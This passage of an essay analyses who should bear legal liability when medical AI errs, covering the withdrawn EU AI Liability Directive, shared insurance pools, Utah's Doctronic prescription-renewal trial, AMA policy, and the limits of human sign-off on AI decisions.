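In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output, which could have helped patients who sued a hospital for misusing an AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so later that year.

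Its withdrawal has a limited effect on doctors and lawyers, because the preamble excluded harm that followed from a human decision when the AI had only provided information or advice. The reason given was that ordinary law can already trace such harm to a person. Most of the professionals in the cases so far made decisions of this kind.

Britain, which has left the EU, still has the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Lawton and colleagues suggest that Britain may need reforms similar to the EU's to prevent clinicians from becoming liability sinks.

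### Insurance pools and Utah's Doctronic trial

Another approach is to share the cost without first deciding who could have prevented the error. Lawton and colleagues describe a proposal by Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham for clinicians and developers to pay into a common insurance scheme, with contributions based on a calculation of risk. The scheme was still only a proposal in 2024. The United States has compensated patients for vaccine injuries in a similar way since the 1980s, using a tax on each dose.

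Suppose hospitals read a million scans a year with AI, errors injure 20 patients, and each needs $500,000 in compensation. A compensation pool would need $10 million, or $10 a scan, plus the cost of running it. If it paid without requiring proof of negligence, patients would get their money sooner and clinicians would avoid a finding of fault.

The pool's effect on safety depends on how it charges developers. Suppose two developers each have half the market, and one's software leads to 10 injuries per million scans while the other's leads to 30. If both pay $10 a scan, neither saves money by making its software safer. If the pool charges by injury record, the first pays $5 a scan and the second pays $15, so the second has a good reason to fix its software. But the pool must then investigate which injuries came from the software and which from the hospital or the radiologist, a question it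 was supposed to avoid, although setting an annual premium requires a less exact answer than a court judgment does.

Lawton and colleagues also say the law might one day treat an AI as a member of the clinical team, with the developer or hospital liable for its conduct, as an employer is for an employee's. A court would have to decide whether to compare the AI with a reasonable clinician or a reasonable AI. A developer would find it awkward to ask for the second, lower standard, since that would amount to admitting its product gives worse advice than the doctors it is meant to help.

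Utah is already testing something similar. Since January 2026 it has allowed the company Doctronic to try out an AI that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Under the plan, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the AI can handle routine renewals without a physician approving each one. The trial was still running in late October, when Tanner reported that Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI said that Utah was considering shared liability, and thought the insurance might signal that more technology companies will accept some liability.

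No physician signs the renewal, so the person who would usually take the blame is absent. The company has a direct reason to avoid errors, and so does its insurer, which can raise the premium or refuse to cover riskier drugs. However, insurance pays only up to its limit, and a young company might not survive a series of claims above it. Renewing a prescription is also much safer than choosing a new drug, so success in Utah wouldn't show that insurers will cover an AI that makes diagnoses.

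Many physicians dislike the idea of licensing AI to practise independently. A resolution put to the AMA (2026) in March called for model legislation against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and against independent licences for AI "providers". Its supporters may be right about the risk to patients. But if AI only advises physicians, they can still be sued, so the AMA's aims of keeping physicians in charge and moving liability away from them partly conflict.

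### Comparing the proposals on the three errors

The next table shows who would probably pay for each error under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Faulty model | Bad deployment | Careless sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA policy | Developer | Hospital, at least if it required the AI | Physician, unless "as intended" covers it |
| RISE Act | Hospital, physician or nobody | Hospital or physician | Physician |
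| EU directive | Developer, if the model is defective | Hospital, under national law | Physician or hospital, under national law |
| Insurance pool | All contributors | All contributors | All contributors |
| Doctronic trial | Company | Company | No sign-off after the early renewals |

The AMA's policy comes closest to placing liability on whoever can prevent each error at the lowest cost, provided that legislators write the physician's protection narrowly. The EU directive does this well for a faulty model and leaves liability for the other two errors mostly unchanged. The RISE Act does it worst for a faulty model, although its disclosure rules would help hospitals and physicians prevent the other two errors.

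One objection to protecting physicians from liability is that they might stop checking the AI's output. Suppose a check takes $5 worth of a physician's time and one check in 100 prevents $1,000 of harm, so each check prevents $10 of harm on average. Liability for that harm gives the physician a financial reason to check, which full protection would remove. A protected physician might still check, out of concern for the patient or for his licence, but it would be unwise to rely on that in a busy clinic.

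This objection seems to apply only to errors that more effort can prevent. The threat of public correction seems to have helped tennis umpires only where they could improve by concentrating harder. Liability is likewise useful for errors that physicians can catch with reasonable effort, but for other errors it mostly gives them a reason to choose whichever decision is easier to defend. The AMA's own example, in Bettelheim, is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, where the physician may have no way to verify the data the system used. Protecting physicians from liability in such cases would reduce their vigilance very little.

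The objection to making developers liable is that they would raise prices or keep useful tools off the market. Consider a program that causes 10 injuries per million scans and prevents 30. If damages are $500,000 per injury, the developer would owe $5 million for the injuries the program causes and receive nothing directly for the $15 million of harm it prevents. The developer would need to charge about $5 more per scan. Hospitals should be willing to pay this if the program saves them more than $5 per scan in claims and treatment, but a hospital with a tight budget may not be, and a developer that can't recover the cost may withdraw a program that prevents more harm than it causes. Compulsory insurance would be hardest on small companies with no safety record to show an insurer.

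That is a real cost, but injured patients, hospitals and physicians' insurers already pay much of it when the program errs. Moving it to the developer makes it visible in the price. The present arrangement may also slow adoption. The AMA has told the White House that worries about liability make physicians hesitate to use AI, but Jesse Ehrenfeld, also of the AMA, told TechNation he thought it was too early to tell whether unsettled policy was holding physicians back.

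Developers may also be able to avoid liability if a regulator has authorised their product. According to Medical Economics (2025), a Louisiana court considered in 2024 whether a device maker could use its authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration to block injury claims. The device wasn't an AI, but many AI devices reach the market by the same route. If such defences succeed, a state law that makes developers liable might have little effect on authorised devices.

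### When a human reviewer adds little

Legislators and hospitals often respond to these difficulties by requiring a human to approve every AI decision. This is attractive because it seems to improve safety and identifies someone to hold responsible. In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies require. He warned that the policies can make faulty algorithms look acceptable while agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them.

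Suppose an AI handles 10,000 prescriptions and gets 100 wrong. Physicians who spend three minutes reviewing each one might catch 60 of the errors, but would need 500 hours. If the hospital pays for only 50 hours, they have 18 seconds per prescription and might catch 10. In both cases the hospital can truthfully report that a physician approved every prescription, including, in the second case, the 90 wrong ones that reach patients.

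More time doesn't help a reviewer who lacks information. A physician who sees only the recommended dose can't tell that the laboratory result behind it is a day old. Forming an opinion first doesn't help much either. Lawton and colleagues point out that a clinician who decides independently and then consults the AI avoids the problem only when the two agree. If they disagree, the clinician still has to choose without knowing how the AI reached its answer. Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result may at least look better to a jury.

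A reviewer also needs the authority to reject an AI's recommendation without being punished. Some call screeners in Allegheny County could override the risk score but believed they mustn't do so too often. A hospital doesn't give reviewers real authority if it requires them to use an AI and questions every disagreement with it.

NSO advises healthcare organisations to consider how much opportunity a clinician, a patient or another system will have to catch an error, which depends partly on how quickly the decision takes effect. A hospital could also measure this by inserting known errors into reviewers' work and counting how many they find. If they caught only one in ten, the hospital would know that it needed a better model, fewer cases per reviewer or an automatic check. The result would also give a court some evidence of what a competent reviewer could have caught.

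### Software that informs without recommending

Lawton and colleagues think part of the problem is software that recommends a single decision, because the patient's wishes then come in only at the end, as a reason to reject the recommendation. They propose software that predicts the outcome of each option, or highlights the most important data, and leaves the decision to the clinician and patient.

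For a patient with diabetes, such a program might predict, to use illustrative figures, a 16% risk of a heart attack with insulin and 17% with tablets. A program that recommends the lowest-risk treatment would choose insulin. A patient who dreads injections might reasonably prefer the tablets, and a doctor given only the predictions could agree without overriding a recommendation. In a more advanced version, the AI would also talk to the patient, ask about worries such as starting insulin, and explain its view to the doctor as a colleague would.

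Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians should be more comfortable accepting liability when software gives them information but no recommendation, because they understand the decision and have a real choice. Evidence from Kentucky gives the idea some support. A recommendation there changed judges' decisions even though most of the judges already knew the risk level, so removing it should leave professionals freer to use their own judgment. A lawyer could similarly use software that finds court decisions and displays the relevant passages instead of drafting the argument.

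It wouldn't remove every problem. Highlighting can draw attention away from what the software doesn't highlight. When the British breast-screening readers used the AI's prompts, they found fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. Predictions can also be wrong. If the true risk with tablets were 30%, the doctor in the example would have no easy way to discover it, and would have based an otherwise sensible conversation with the patient on a wrong number.

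Lawton and colleagues therefore want developers to be liable for defective information under a reformed product liability law, and clinicians to be liable for how they use that information. Without that reform, the new design could leave clinicians worse off. HeartWise also argued that its program only informed the doctors, and that argument would be easier to win for software that never recommends anything.
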